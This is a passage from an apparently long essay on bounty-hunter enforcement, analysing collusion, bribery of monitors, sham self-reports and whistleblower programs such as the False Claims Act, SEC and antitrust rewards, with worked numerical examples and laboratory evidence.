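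Tirole's approach led to the idea that the principal can often use only collusion-proof rules without losing anything. Suppose an agent gains $100 when the supervisor hides a finding, and pays the supervisor $40 to hide it, keeping $60. The principal could instead pay the supervisor $40 and let the agent keep $60 when the supervisor reports truthfully. Everyone has the same amount of money as before, but the principal learns the truth. The agent and supervisor cannot gain by hiding the finding, because they already receive $100 between them.

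A bounty program that collects the full fine from the target can prevent a private deal by offering a bounty as large as the fine, or somewhat smaller if secrecy is expensive. If hiding a payment wastes a fifth of it, the hunter receives at most $40 million of the lab's $50 million, so a $40 million bounty is enough. Hanson's obstacles therefore reduce the bounty that the state needs to offer.

Outbidding every bribe may still not be worth the money. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, consider a principal that cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and has to reward both for refusing a bribe. If nine hunters in ten would report the lab for $10 million no matter what bribe it offered, raising the bounty to $50 million to win over the tenth would give the other nine an extra $360 million in total. Tolerating some bribery can be cheaper, although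 it weakens deterrence.

The principal can also send someone who does not take bribes. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993), shareholders can use internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, or external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. A heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe he may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. The best contract may therefore include random external audits. A bounty program could similarly have government inspectors examine some of the companies that no hunter has reported.

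The prisoner's dilemma model covers cases where nobody is reliably honest. Suppose an agent will lose $100,000 if a supervisor tells the truth. The principal sends two supervisors at the same time. If their reports agree, neither is rewarded or punished. If they disagree, the one with proof receives $60,000, and the liar suffers a punishment as bad as losing $60,000. The agent can offer each supervisor at most $50,000. One supervisor's payoffs are as follows.

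| | The other supervisor tells the truth | The other supervisor lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | $0 | $60,000 |
| Take the bribe and lie | −$10,000 | $50,000 |

Each supervisor earns more by telling the truth, whatever the other does. Dividing the bribes unequally does not help the agent, because at least one supervisor would be offered $50,000 or less. Since both tell the truth, the principal never pays the reward and pays only for the second supervisor. Under what Kofman and Lawarrée call a "bounty-hunter" scheme, the principal would instead pay a single supervisor enough to match any bribe, which would cost $100,000 for each truthful report.

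The supervisors must not be able to talk to each other, and collusion becomes more likely if the same pair work together repeatedly. Sending two supervisors every time may also be too expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée examine a principal that sends the second only sometimes, after the first has cleared the agent. They find that collusion survives if the principal always tells supervisors whether they are first or second, and also if it never does. To prevent collusion, the principal has to tell the second supervisor sometimes but not always, and keep the agent from knowing when. A supervisor who knows that a colleague has already lied is sure of the reward for exposing him, and so demands a larger bribe than the agent can profitably pay.

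Freelance hunters do not fit this design very well. A supervisor must file a report, which a second supervisor can contradict, but a hunter who takes a bribe usually files nothing. To punish the hunter, the state would have to prove that the hunter had the evidence and sold it. Without a credible punishment, the program depends on the reward alone, and with two hunters the reward has to be more than half the fine.

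The state can also make it harder for a target to know how much a hunter would accept to stay silent. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2016) proposes giving monitors random rewards that the target cannot observe. Suppose every hunter can earn a $20 million bounty for reporting a lab that faces a $50 million fine. If the lab can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it offers slightly more than $20 million and always avoids the fine. Now suppose half the hunters can earn $40 million and half can earn nothing, and the lab cannot tell which. The lab does best to offer a trivial sum, which only the hunters with no bounty accept. The average bounty is still $20 million, but the lab now expects to lose $25 million, and the state learns of half the offenses.

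The gain disappears if hunters can prove the size of their bounty to the lab. The lab would then pay slightly more than $40 million to each hunter with a $40 million bounty, pay the others almost nothing, and avoid every report. The program would need to tell each hunter their bounty without giving them proof they could show the lab. Ortner and Chassang also warn that random rewards are not always best, because the result depends on what the target and the monitor already know about each other.

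### Threats instead of payments

A target may find it cheaper to frighten a potential hunter than to pay one. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) model an agent who threatens to retaliate against a monitor if the authorities intervene. If the authorities intervene only after a report, the agent can infer from any intervention that the monitor has reported. The agent can therefore limit retaliation to monitors who report, and a monitor who believes the threat stays silent. As a result, an authority that reacts too strongly to reports may stop receiving them.

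The authority can respond by making inspections a weaker sign that someone complained. It might inspect 60 percent of factories where an employee complained and 20 percent of those where nobody did. A manager who punishes an employee after every inspection will then often punish someone who kept quiet. Punishing loyal employees hurts the manager and gives employees less reason to keep quiet. But the authority ignores 40 percent of complaints and uses some inspections on factories where nobody complained.

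*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested a related idea in phone surveys of workers at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. In one version, the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint did not prove that a worker had made one. Compared with asking directly, this raised reports of physical harassment by 290 percent from a base of 1.5 percent, sexual harassment by 271 percent from 1.8 percent, and threatening behavior by 45 percent from 9.9 percent.

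Researchers can still recover the true rate because they know how much noise they added. Suppose 50 of 1,000 workers complain and the survey turns 20 percent of the other 950 answers into complaints. It records 240 complaints, and only about one in five is real. If nobody had complained, it would have recorded 200. The extra 40 are 80 percent of the real complaints, since the other 20 percent would have been recorded anyway. Dividing 40 by 0.8 gives the true number, 50.

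These results suggest that many complaints went unreported out of fear. The method is less useful for a bounty program, which needs to know who reported so it can pay them, and needs evidence that can convict a particular offender. An agency could use the method to choose which factories to inspect, but hunters or inspectors would then have to find the proof.

### English laws against friendly suits

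By the fifteenth century, English offenders were making private deals inside the courts. Many statutes allowed anyone to bring a *popular action*, an early form of qui tam suit, but an offender could be sued only once for the same offense. According to a statute of 1488, reprinted in Alexander's *British statutes in force in Maryland* (1912), offenders arranged for a cooperative plaintiff to sue them first. If an honest plaintiff had already sued, the offender delayed that case and had a friend bring another. The friend then won through a confession or a sham trial, or formally released the offender, who used the result to block the honest suit.

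Parliament let the honest plaintiff continue if he proved that the earlier case was collusive. As Alexander records, a defendant found to have colluded faced two years in prison, and a private person's release could no longer stop a popular action. But a plaintiff could not allege collusion if a jury had already decided either the original issue or the question of collusion. A friend of the offender might therefore still protect him by deliberately presenting a weak case to a jury.

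A friendly judgment or a signed release is worth little to the target if another hunter can have it set aside. The remedy also gives other hunters a reason to look for collusion, because one who gets the deal set aside can then seek the penalty. It does nothing about a hunter who takes money and never sues, unless somebody else has the evidence.

In 1576, Parliament restricted private settlements through an act that Kilty's *English Statutes* lists as "to redress disorders in common informers." An informer could settle with a target only after the target had answered the charge in court, and only with the court's consent. An informer who deliberately delayed the suit, dropped it or lost it also had to pay the defendant's costs and damages, according to the text in Alexander.

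An informer who took money without the court's consent had to stand in the pillory for two hours on market day, could never inform again, and owed £10. According to Alexander, half went to the Queen and half to the person wronged. The act covered pretended offenses as well as real ones, so it applied whether the informer extorted an innocent person or took a bribe from a guilty one. The £5 share could encourage an innocent victim to complain, but it would not tempt a guilty target who had just avoided a £50 penalty and would have to reveal the offense to claim the money.

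Neither statute seems to have solved the problem, although no good figures survive to measure their effect. Parliament passed the act of 1576 as a temporary measure and then made it permanent, which suggests that legislators still thought it necessary. Beck describes recurring abuses and widespread contempt for informers over the following centuries, and blames the conflict between the informer's financial interest and the public interest. The *Common Informers Act 1951* abolished the procedure in Great Britain. In the debate on the bill (Hansard, 1951), one member said that public opinion in the seventeenth century would have accepted some control over informers but not their abolition.

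### Settlements and silence agreements in the United States

The False Claims Act kept a version of the Elizabethan rule. A private plaintiff can drop a qui tam suit only if the court and the Attorney General consent in writing and give their reasons. Federal appeals courts disagree about how freely the government may object to a settlement in a case it has chosen not to take over. In *Government Control over Qui Tam*, Li recommends giving the government broad authority to object.

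The consent rule is probably more effective than its English predecessor because the Justice Department already has the plaintiff's evidence before any settlement and can use it even if the defendant pays the plaintiff to withdraw. An Elizabethan court asked to approve a settlement often had little information beyond what the two parties chose to tell it.

A target can try to make a deal before the hunter files, for example by paying a departing employee to give up all legal claims. In *Green v. Northrop* (1995), a federal appeals court refused to enforce such a release against a qui tam plaintiff because the government had not known about the allegations when he signed. Like the statute of 1488, the decision makes the hunter's promise less valuable, because a company that pays for silence cannot rely on a court to enforce it.

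Securities law goes further by prohibiting the attempt. Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011, bars anyone from impeding a person's contact with the commission about a possible violation, including through a confidentiality agreement. In September 2024 the SEC announced that seven public companies would pay more than $3 million in total for violating the rule with agreements that required employees to give up their right to whistleblower awards. Employees who signed could still report, but the companies had tried to reduce B to zero, which would leave nearly the whole fine as a gain from silence.

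This rule works best against standard contracts, which many employees sign and any of them can show to the SEC. It is much less effective against a cash payment to the only person who knows about the violation. Prohibiting that payment adds a risk of punishment, but the state will seldom discover it unless the hunter or the target reveals it. Requiring hunters to hand over their evidence early protects cases that reach the government, and the courts' refusal to enforce private releases makes deals struck before then less reliable. When nobody has yet reported the evidence, the state has to depend on a bounty close to the fine, or on there being too many other witnesses for the target to afford to pay them all.

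## Can offenders profit by reporting themselves?

When the bounty is close to the fine, it is hard for an offender to pay witnesses to stay silent, but an offender who secretly collects the bounty gets most of the fine back. Yet states often want offenders to report themselves and encourage it by reducing the penalty.

### When confession saves money

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) analyze how large that reduction should be in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, inspectors examine a random fraction p of the population, and anyone they find guilty pays a fine, F. An offender can instead confess in advance, pay a smaller amount and avoid the examination. Offenders who care only about the average outcome will confess if the smaller amount is no more than p × F.

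Suppose a chemical company could save money by secretly dumping waste. The fine is $50 million and there is a 30 percent chance that an inspection reveals the dumping, so staying silent costs the company $15 million on average. If the state charges $15 million for a confession, it deters dumping just as well, because companies will still dump only if they gain more than $15 million from it. But the state no longer needs to inspect the companies that confess. If 200 of 1,000 companies dump waste and all of them confess, the state inspects 30 percent of the other 800, which means 240 inspections instead of 300. At $100,000 per inspection, this saves $6 million.

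The state must keep inspecting companies that report nothing, because offenders confess only while silence is risky. It must also process every confession, whereas without confessions it would collect money only from the 30 percent of offenders it caught. In the example, this extra work costs the state more than it saves if collecting a payment costs more than about $43,000. For some offenses, confessions save the state nothing. When a driver confesses to speeding, the police still need an officer on the road to watch everyone else.

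Kaplow and Shavell's discount is F × (1 − p), or $35 million in the example. They recommend a smaller discount once the police have evidence. If the police have raised the chance of conviction to 90 percent, the company should save only $5 million by confessing. They also observe that real discounts are often too small to persuade anyone to confess.

Their scheme must change to work with bounty hunters. Hunters, unlike salaried inspectors, earn money only from convictions. If every offender confessed, hunters would have nothing to find and would stop looking, and offenders could safely stay silent again. The state would have to keep some inspectors of its own or pay hunters for searches that find nothing.

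### The sham self-report

An offender can also create its own discount by having a confederate report it and return the bounty. Let β be the share of the fine that the state pays as a bounty. (In the model of false reports, β was the chance of a wrongful acquittal.) The company pays F and gets back β × F, so the offense costs it (1 − β) × F. Waiting costs p × F on average. The sham report is therefore cheaper when

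(1 − β) × F < p × F, or β > 1 − p

Suppose the fine is $50 million, the bounty is 80 percent of the fine, and the chance of getting caught is 30 percent. If a confederate reports the company, the company pays $50 million and the confederate collects $40 million, for a net cost of $10 million. Waiting for a hunter would cost $15 million on average. A company that could gain $12 million from dumping would therefore obey the law if it had to wait for a hunter, but would break it if it could arrange a sham report.

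Kaplow and Shavell recommend a discount for confessing that equals the threshold, 1 − p, as a share of the fine. With a 70 percent bounty, a sham report would cost the offender $15 million, the same as an ordinary confession, and would not weaken deterrence. Any larger bounty gives the offender too big a discount. But the state sets the bounty to motivate hunters, and the right bounty for that purpose may be far from the right discount for a confession.

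A sham report leaves the company worse off than waiting if the confederate keeps more than an eighth of the $40 million bounty. The confederate could even keep all of it, and the company could hardly ask a court to help. The company also gains only if the conviction protects it from later hunters. Fifteenth-century offenders arranged for friends to sue them first to get this protection.

A conviction also leaves a record. Extinction Bounties expects insurers to raise the premiums of people who turn themselves in, and to make them too expensive to employ if the offense was serious. Suppose a record costs the company another R. The sham report then costs $10 million + R, while waiting costs 0.3 × ($50 million + R), so the company prefers to wait if R is more than about $7.1 million. But the record discourages honest confessions just as much. With R at $7.1 million, the state would have to lower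 the price of a confession from $15 million to $10 million to keep offenders coming forward.

### Waiting for a warning

An offender can wait until a hunter seems close and then have the confederate file the sham report first. If the company always notices in time, it pays the $10 million only in the 30 percent of cases where a hunter would have caught it, for an average of $3 million. If it notices in only half of those cases, the average is $9 million, still less than the cost of an immediate report.

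This works even with a small bounty. If the bounty is 20 percent of the fine, an immediate sham report costs $40 million and isn't worthwhile. But a company that always gets a warning would pay that only 30 percent of the time, or $12 million on average, which is $3 million less than doing nothing would cost. The company would also take the bounty from the hunter who had done the work. Hunters would have to investigate more secretly, and some would give up.

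### The gap between the fine and the bounty

A guilty company loses F − B on a sham report, which is the same amount that it and a hunter can share through a private deal. Reducing this gap therefore discourages private deals but encourages sham reports. The table shows this tradeoff for the $50 million fine and the 30 percent chance of detection.

| Bounty | F − B: gain from a private deal, and cost of an immediate sham report | Saving from a sham report compared with waiting |
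|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $40 million | −$25 million |
| $35 million | $15 million | $0 |
| $40 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| $50 million | $0 | $15 million |

One bounty can prevent both private deals and sham reports only if the deals are expensive to arrange. When secrecy wastes a fifth of any payment for silence, the bounty must be at least $40 million to stop private deals but at most $35 million to prevent sham reports, so no amount does both. If the chance of detection were 10 percent, the limit for sham reports would rise to $45 million, and any bounty between $40 million and $45 million would prevent both. In general, the share that secrecy wastes must be at least as large as the chance of detection. A bigger bounty makes this harder because it attracts more hunters, who raise the chance of detection. Even a bounty in the right range would not stop a company that waits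 for a warning.

### No bounty for a confession

Hanson's *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* proposes that when an offender or its insurer reports an offense quickly, nobody receives a bounty and the fine is lower. The lower fine follows from Hanson's formula, which sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance of catching the offender. If the dumping does $15 million of harm and hunters catch 30 percent of offenders, the fine is $50 million before enforcement costs. An offender who confesses is certain to pay, so its fine should be $15 million. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning gives the same figure.

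The rule works well if offenders confess openly. But with an 80 percent bounty, a company pays $15 million if it confesses openly and only $10 million if it has a confederate report it, so it will choose the sham report. To prevent this, the state must either keep the bounty at or below $35 million or identify the confederates.

The requirement to confess quickly is also difficult to apply. The discount should shrink as evidence accumulates, but the state cannot see what private hunters have found. If the company could still confess for $15 million after noticing a hunter, it would stay silent until then and pay an average of only $4.5 million. To prevent this, hunters could deposit sealed, dated evidence with the court, which could deny the discount to any offender already named in it. Hunters would then need some reason not to submit guesses.

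Letting offenders confess at a discount can also reduce bribery. In the model in *Self Reporting Reduces Corruption in Law Enforcement* (Burlando and Motta, 2007), the state has to offer police officers large bonuses so that they will report offenders instead of taking bribes. When offenders can confess at a discount, they pay the state directly and have no reason to bribe an officer. The state still offers the bonuses but no longer has to pay them, so it could offer officers a bounty close to the fine at little cost. This wouldn't work if anyone could collect the bounty, because an offender would send a confederate to report the offense instead of confessing.

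### Destroying part of the fine and excluding planners

Another remedy is to destroy part of every fine, as some blockchains do with penalties. If at least 30 percent of the $50 million is destroyed, an immediate sham report costs the company and its confederate at least $15 million, however they divide the rest. The Treasury could keep the money with the same effect on the company, but destroying it prevents the government from profiting from crime. Destroying part of the fine does not help with private deals, because the company and a hunter can save the $15 million by keeping the case out of court.

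The rule that would deny a bounty to the planner of a staged crime could also stop sham reports, if it covered anyone acting for the planner. If the state traces a fraction q of sham reports to the company and takes back the $40 million bounty, a sham report costs the company an average of $10 million + q × $40 million. This is more than the $15 million cost of waiting when q is above one in eight. If the state also charges the company a second $50 million fine, it needs to trace only about one in eighteen. Unlike a smaller bounty, this remedy doesn't reduce the reward for genuine hunters, so it is probably the best of those considered here. It depends on the state being able to trace the money after paying the bounty.

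### Paying the first conspirator to confess

Refusing to pay anyone who took part in an offense would go too far, because conspirators often have the best evidence. In *Divide et Impera* (2004), Spagnolo argues that the first member of a cartel (a group of firms that secretly agree on prices) to report it should receive the fines of all the others. If four firms each face a $10 million fine, the first to report pays nothing and collects $30 million. Each firm knows that its three partners have the same offer, which makes the agreement hard to trust. Buccirossi and colleagues explain that in Spagnolo's model, limited fines can deter every cartel even if the authorities never inspect anyone.

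Most competition authorities offer only *leniency*, which reduces or cancels the fine of a firm that reports its own cartel. Leniency can deter cartels too, since a firm that breaks the agreement can protect itself from the fine by reporting at the same time. But it lowers the fine a firm can expect for joining a cartel. Motta and Polo (2002) find that the benefit outweighs this drawback when the authority has limited resources, and that leniency should remain available after an investigation has begun.

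Spagnolo's reward has a weakness similar to the sham report's. All the fines stay within the cartel, so β is 1 for the group as a whole. If the four firms take turns reporting, each collects $30 million once, pays $10 million three times, and breaks even. If the state kept 40 percent of the fines, each firm would lose $12 million over the four cases. The firms would also have to trust each other through repeated convictions, and a court would presumably notice the same four firms coming back.

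### Bradley Birkenfeld's $104 million

The largest test of paying a participant involved the Swiss bank UBS. Bradley Birkenfeld, an American banker there, had helped rich clients hide money from the U.S. tax authorities. In 2007 he began telling the U.S. government how the bank did it. UBS paid $780 million in 2009 and handed over the names of American clients. Prosecutors acknowledged that they would probably not have discovered the scheme without Birkenfeld, but they charged him, saying he had concealed his dealings with his biggest client. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. In September 2012, soon after his release, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) awarded him $104 million.

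U.S. law allows the IRS to reduce the award of someone who planned and initiated the tax evasion, and forbids any award if that person has been convicted for doing so. An accomplice who did not plan the scheme can still collect after a conviction, as Birkenfeld did.

The award was about 13 percent of what UBS paid. At that rate, UBS could have gained from an immediate sham report only if its chance of getting caught was above 87 percent. Birkenfeld's incentives were very different because UBS paid the penalty, while he received $104 million and spent about two and a half years in prison. Many people would accept that trade. Keeping the bounty far below the total fine does not stop an accomplice from profiting, because he compares the bounty with his own punishment.

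That could tempt someone to join a criminal project in order to report it. Extinction Bounties calls this person a "mole" and expects the trick to work only once, because insurers and employers will remember the mole's name. But a mole who has only one chance has a reason to choose a very large case. Birkenfeld does not seem to have been a mole, since he joined UBS in 2001 and Congress did not guarantee awards of this kind until December 2006. His case is good evidence that a reward can be worth paying to an accomplice, but it is little help in estimating how often rewards attract people into crime.

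An insider who is already involved may also delay reporting while the offense and the reward grow. Suppose a fraud grows by $10 million a month, the reward is 20 percent of the total, and there is a 5 percent chance each month that someone else will report it first. Waiting another month adds $2 million to the reward but risks losing all of it. The insider does best to wait until the fraud reaches $190 million, which takes 19 months. If the monthly chance that someone else reports first is 20 percent, the insider does best to report at $40 million. Rival witnesses therefore shorten the delay. A cap on the reward would too. With a $10 million cap, the insider has no reason to wait once the fraud reaches $50 million. A bounty that rises with time, as Hanson suggests, would encourage longer delays.

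### Cartels in the laboratory

It is hard to tell whether rewards prevent cartels, because nobody can count the cartels that were never caught. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, created cartels in a laboratory. In 2007 they recruited 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome to play in pairs as competing firms. Each player chose a price from 0 to 12. If both chose the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points, and if both chose 9, each earned 180. But if one chose 7 and the other chose 9, the player with the lower price earned 296 and the other earned 20.

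Before choosing, the two could discuss prices, which counted as forming a cartel. Except where cartels were legal, each undetected cartel had a 10 percent chance of discovery every round, and each player was fined 200 points if it was discovered. Players could report the cartel secretly before seeing their partner's price, or openly afterward. With leniency, a player who reported alone paid no fine. With rewards, that player also received the partner's 200-point fine. If both reported at once, each paid half the fine.

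| Rule | Pairs forming a new cartel in a given round | Pairs in a cartel | Cartels reported in a given round | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartels legal | 72% | 96% | Not possible | 4.9 |
| Fines only | 32% | 58% | 9% | 5.3 |
| Fines and leniency | 18% | 26% | 51% | 4.8 |
| Fines and rewards | 22% | 23% | 94% | 4.0 |

Fines and leniency reduced the number of cartels, but neither brought the average price clearly below its level when cartels were legal, because the cartels that formed charged more. Only rewards lowered the average price, although it remained above the competitive level of 3. Under rewards, players reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same round they formed them.

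Self-reporting could also hold a cartel together. Under fines alone, a player whose partner had broken the price agreement reported the cartel 29 percent of the time, even though the player also lost 200 points by doing so. When Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report, average cartel prices in Rome fell from 5.0 to 3.6. The threat of being reported had apparently helped keep partners to the agreement.

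The rewards also tempted some players to create offenses. Players tried to start a cartel 48 percent of the time under rewards, compared with 38 percent under leniency. Most seem to have wanted to trick their partner. A player who persuaded the partner to charge 9, then charged 7 and secretly reported the cartel, earned 496 points, while the partner lost 180. No pair took turns collecting the reward, although this would have let both keep their cartel profits without losing anything to fines.

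### Where the experiments disagree

An earlier experiment, *Blowing the Whistle* (2007) by Jose Apesteguia, Martin Dufwenberg and Reinhard Selten, found no such benefit from rewards. As Bigoni and colleagues describe it, groups of three played a single round, and the fine was 10 percent of a firm's revenue. Leniency deterred cartels, but when a firm that reported could also collect a share of the others' fines, groups formed more cartels than under ordinary fines. Apesteguia and his coauthors suspected that rewards would work better if people played repeatedly, and the later experiment supports this. Players who have lost 180 points to a partner's trick have reason to be more careful next time. But the experiments also differ in other ways, including group size and how fines worked, so repetition may not be the whole explanation.

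In bribery experiments, however, Wu and Abbink (2013) found in *Reward Self-Reporting to Deter Corruption* that rewards for reporting a bribe were a strong deterrent when the two parties did not expect to meet again, but a weak one when they did. People who need each other's future business have more to lose from a betrayal. In the published version, Abbink and Wu (2017) report that rewards were highly effective when both the client and the official could claim them, but did not significantly reduce corruption when only one could.

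That result suggests that excluding planners from rewards is risky, because it leaves only one person in a two-person deal who can claim the reward. But Bigoni and colleagues also tried excluding the ringleader from leniency, as U.S. cartel policy does, and found that this did not affect deterrence, although prices rose. They treat this result as preliminary because they did not design the experiment to test it. A practical compromise is to exclude planners from rewards but still offer them a lower penalty for confessing.

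Another experiment, *Effects of Institutional History and Leniency on Collusive Corruption and Tax Evasion* (2017), found no evidence that leniency encourages people to offer bribes by giving them a way to escape punishment later. With leniency, participants accepted fewer bribes and paid more tax.

Laboratory experiments with students can show whether an incentive works on people who understand it, but the size of the effect may not carry over to companies. Even students behaved differently in different cities. Under leniency, participants in Stockholm tried to form a cartel at the start of 53 percent of their pairings, compared with 22 percent in Rome. The stakes were also low. The 200-point fine was worth about one euro and did not grow with the cartel's profits.

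The absence of turn-taking is particularly weak evidence about how executives who have known each other for years, and can discuss whatever they like, would behave. Players could send each other only proposed prices, so they couldn't suggest taking turns, and the average pairing lasted fewer than seven rounds.

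## How well do present-day reward programs contain these failures?

Existing bounty programs offer evidence about real companies and bounty hunters. Two of the largest are the False Claims Act and the SEC's whistleblower program.

### How the False Claims Act filters lawsuits

A company that knowingly overcharges the federal government owes three times the loss, plus penalties. The hunter typically receives 15 to 30 percent of the recovery, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. A $10 million overcharge therefore leads to a fine of at least $30 million and a bounty of $4.5 million to $9 million.

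The hunter does not have to swear to the complaint, but a lawyer who signs a baseless one risks sanctions. The hunter must give the Justice Department nearly all the important evidence while the case is still secret. The department can take over the case, leave the hunter to pursue it alone, or ask the court to dismiss it. The bounty is usually 15 to 25 percent if the department takes over and 25 to 30 percent if it declines. The first hunter's suit blocks later suits based on the same facts. A hunter usually cannot sue over facts that are already public unless that hunter was the original source. If a hunter continues alone with a clearly frivolous suit and loses, the court can make the hunter pay the defendant's legal costs.

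Hunters filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in the fiscal year ending September 2025, up from the previous record of 980 the year before. Qui tam cases produced $5.34 billion in settlements and judgments, 78 percent of the money recovered under the act that year. Hunters received $330 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*.

That is only 6 percent of the total, far below the usual range. Much of the difference comes from two judgments in cases the government had declined, $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen and $290 million against CVS Caremark. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* explains that both companies have appealed, so nobody has yet received a bounty from either judgment. If both judgments survive and the companies pay in full, the hunters should receive at least another $470 million. If the companies win,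 more than a third of the year's qui tam total will disappear.

Since 1986, cases that the government joined or otherwise pursued have accounted for 87 percent of the money recovered in qui tam suits. This is probably both because the Justice Department is good at recognizing strong cases and because its lawyers turn average cases into strong ones, but the totals don't show how much each contributes.

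A related complaint is that specialized law firms file weak suits in bulk and hope for settlements. The legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom's *Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (2012) examined this complaint using records of more than 4,000 qui tam suits. Firms with more experience of these suits did better than newcomers, whereas one would expect them to do worse if they were filing weak cases in bulk. Experienced firms may attract better clients, so the result does not prove that their experience improved the cases.

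The recent growth in suits comes mostly from outside health care and defense, the act's traditional subjects. Between 2023 and 2025 the annual number rose by 585, with health care accounting for 110 of the increase and defense for one. Suits involving other agencies rose from 324 to 798. Some of the new suits may expose fraud that hunters used to ignore, such as evasion of customs duties, which the department has made a priority. Others may be weak. Most qui tam cases take years to finish, so it is too early to tell how many of the new suits have merit.

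### What happens to tips at the SEC

The SEC gives hunters less power. They submit tips under penalty of perjury, and only the agency can bring the case. It pays 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects if the information was original, led to a successful case, and produced sanctions above $1 million. If the SEC collects the full sanctions, the smallest bounty is about $100,000. This minimum gives hunters little reason to report trivial violations, but it would not discourage a company that wanted to distract investigators.

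The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the fiscal year ending September 2025. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes about 12,000 of them to two people, who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Even at five minutes each, discarding those 12,000 tips would have taken staff 1,000 hours.

The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in 2025. But this rule covers people who claim a share of a case their tip had nothing to do with, so it does not limit people who send thousands of tips and never ask for an award.

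The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year and refused awards to 275, so only about 15 percent of those who received a final decision succeeded. Most of the others may have told the truth, because the SEC also refuses awards when its staff never used the tip or when the person came forward only after investigators had asked about the matter. One whistleblower who was granted an award had saved the staff considerable time but received no payment because the SEC had not yet collected anything from the offender.

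In 2025 the SEC also reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had delayed reporting unreasonably, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. These reductions lower the reward for letting a fraud grow, but they don't exclude accomplices altogether. The report does not give their size, so it is hard to judge whether they are large enough to change when insiders report.

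SEC whistleblower payments rose to more than $158 million across 65 awards in fiscal year 2026. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, still describes the agency as less generous than in the years of its largest awards. Smoak writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, and annual totals depend heavily on a few large cases, so neither the increase nor the complaint is strong evidence of a typical hunter's chances.

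Future awards will depend on how much the SEC collects from offenders. The SEC (2026) reported orders for $1.095 billion in its 2026 enforcement results, but counted $235 million of that as already satisfied by a separate case. Even if tips had led to every case and offenders paid the remaining $860 million in full, a 30 percent bounty would come to $258 million.

### Paying for reports of cartels

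The Justice Department's Antitrust Division long relied on leniency to break up cartels, and in July 2025 it also began paying for reports. An individual can receive up to 30 percent of a criminal fine or other recovery of at least $1 million, as Weil's *A Million Reasons to Report* explains.

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division pays whistleblowers through the U.S. Postal Service, so the offense must have harmed the Postal Service's property or revenue, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Department of Justice Antitrust Division Announces Whistleblower Rewards Program*. The first case suggests that this requirement is easy to meet. EBLOCK, a company that ran online auctions of used cars, paid a $3.28 million fine over a bid-rigging scheme. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the scheme was linked to the Postal Service because related documents had gone through the mail.

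The first whistleblower paid under the DOJ's Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program received $1 million, about 30 percent of the fine. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) quotes an official, Omed Assefi, describing a "frenzy" of new reports in the program's first eight months. He did not say how many were accurate.

An employee can now report a cartel before the employer applies for leniency, which makes it riskier for a company to wait. Spagnolo hoped to start a race like this between cartel members, and it now includes their staff. Antitrust officials had earlier seemed to worry that juries would distrust paid witnesses. The EBLOCK case did not test this, because no jury heard the whistleblower. The company instead signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend the charges while the company meets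 agreed conditions.

### Do rewards expose more fraud?

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, which identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The paper compared health care with other industries because the government pays for much of American health care, so employees there can often collect a bounty under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds where rewards were available and 14 percent where they were not.

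This large difference concerns who exposed the known frauds, not how many came to light. If auditors, journalists and others exposed 59 frauds in each of two industries, employees would expose another 41 in the industry with rewards and about 10 in the other, so rewards would raise the total from 69 to 100. But if employees reported only frauds that an auditor would soon have found, the total would not change. Health care also differs from other industries in ways besides its rewards. For example, a nurse may recognize a false bill more easily than a bank clerk recognizes a false balance sheet.

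Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found no sign that stronger rewards led to more frivolous suits. British financial regulators advised against rewards in 2014, partly because they feared malicious reports and entrapment. *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* (2021), by Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo, compared such objections with the American record and found little evidence for them.

This is reassuring about programs with heavy screening, where a false report has to get past government lawyers and whoever files it risks a perjury charge or a large legal bill. A scheme that paid bounties without such screening produced a very different result.

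### The false-marking suits

American patent law forbids a company to label a product with a patent that does not cover it, if the company intends to deceive the public. Until 2011, anyone could sue over a false label and keep half the fine, which was up to $500 per offense. Courts had often treated a whole production run as one offense, so the bounty was at most $250 and few people sued.

In December 2009 a federal appeals court ruled in *Forest Group v. Bon Tool* that every mislabeled article was a separate offense. The maximum fine for a company that had sold a million of them rose from $500 to $500 million. The court argued that false labels can scare off competitors and that a $500 fine would not deter anyone. It also said judges could set a much smaller fine per article. The trial judge in the case later imposed $180 for each of 38 articles, or $6,840 in total.

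Hunters then filed roughly a thousand suits in less than two years. Many concerned expired patents, so a hunter could find a target by reading labels in a shop and checking the dates in public records. In one case a patent lawyer sued Solo Cup over more than 21 billion disposable lids. The maximum fine would have been over $10 trillion. Solo Cup won because it had not intended to deceive anyone. It had kept using old molds to avoid the cost of replacing them all at once.

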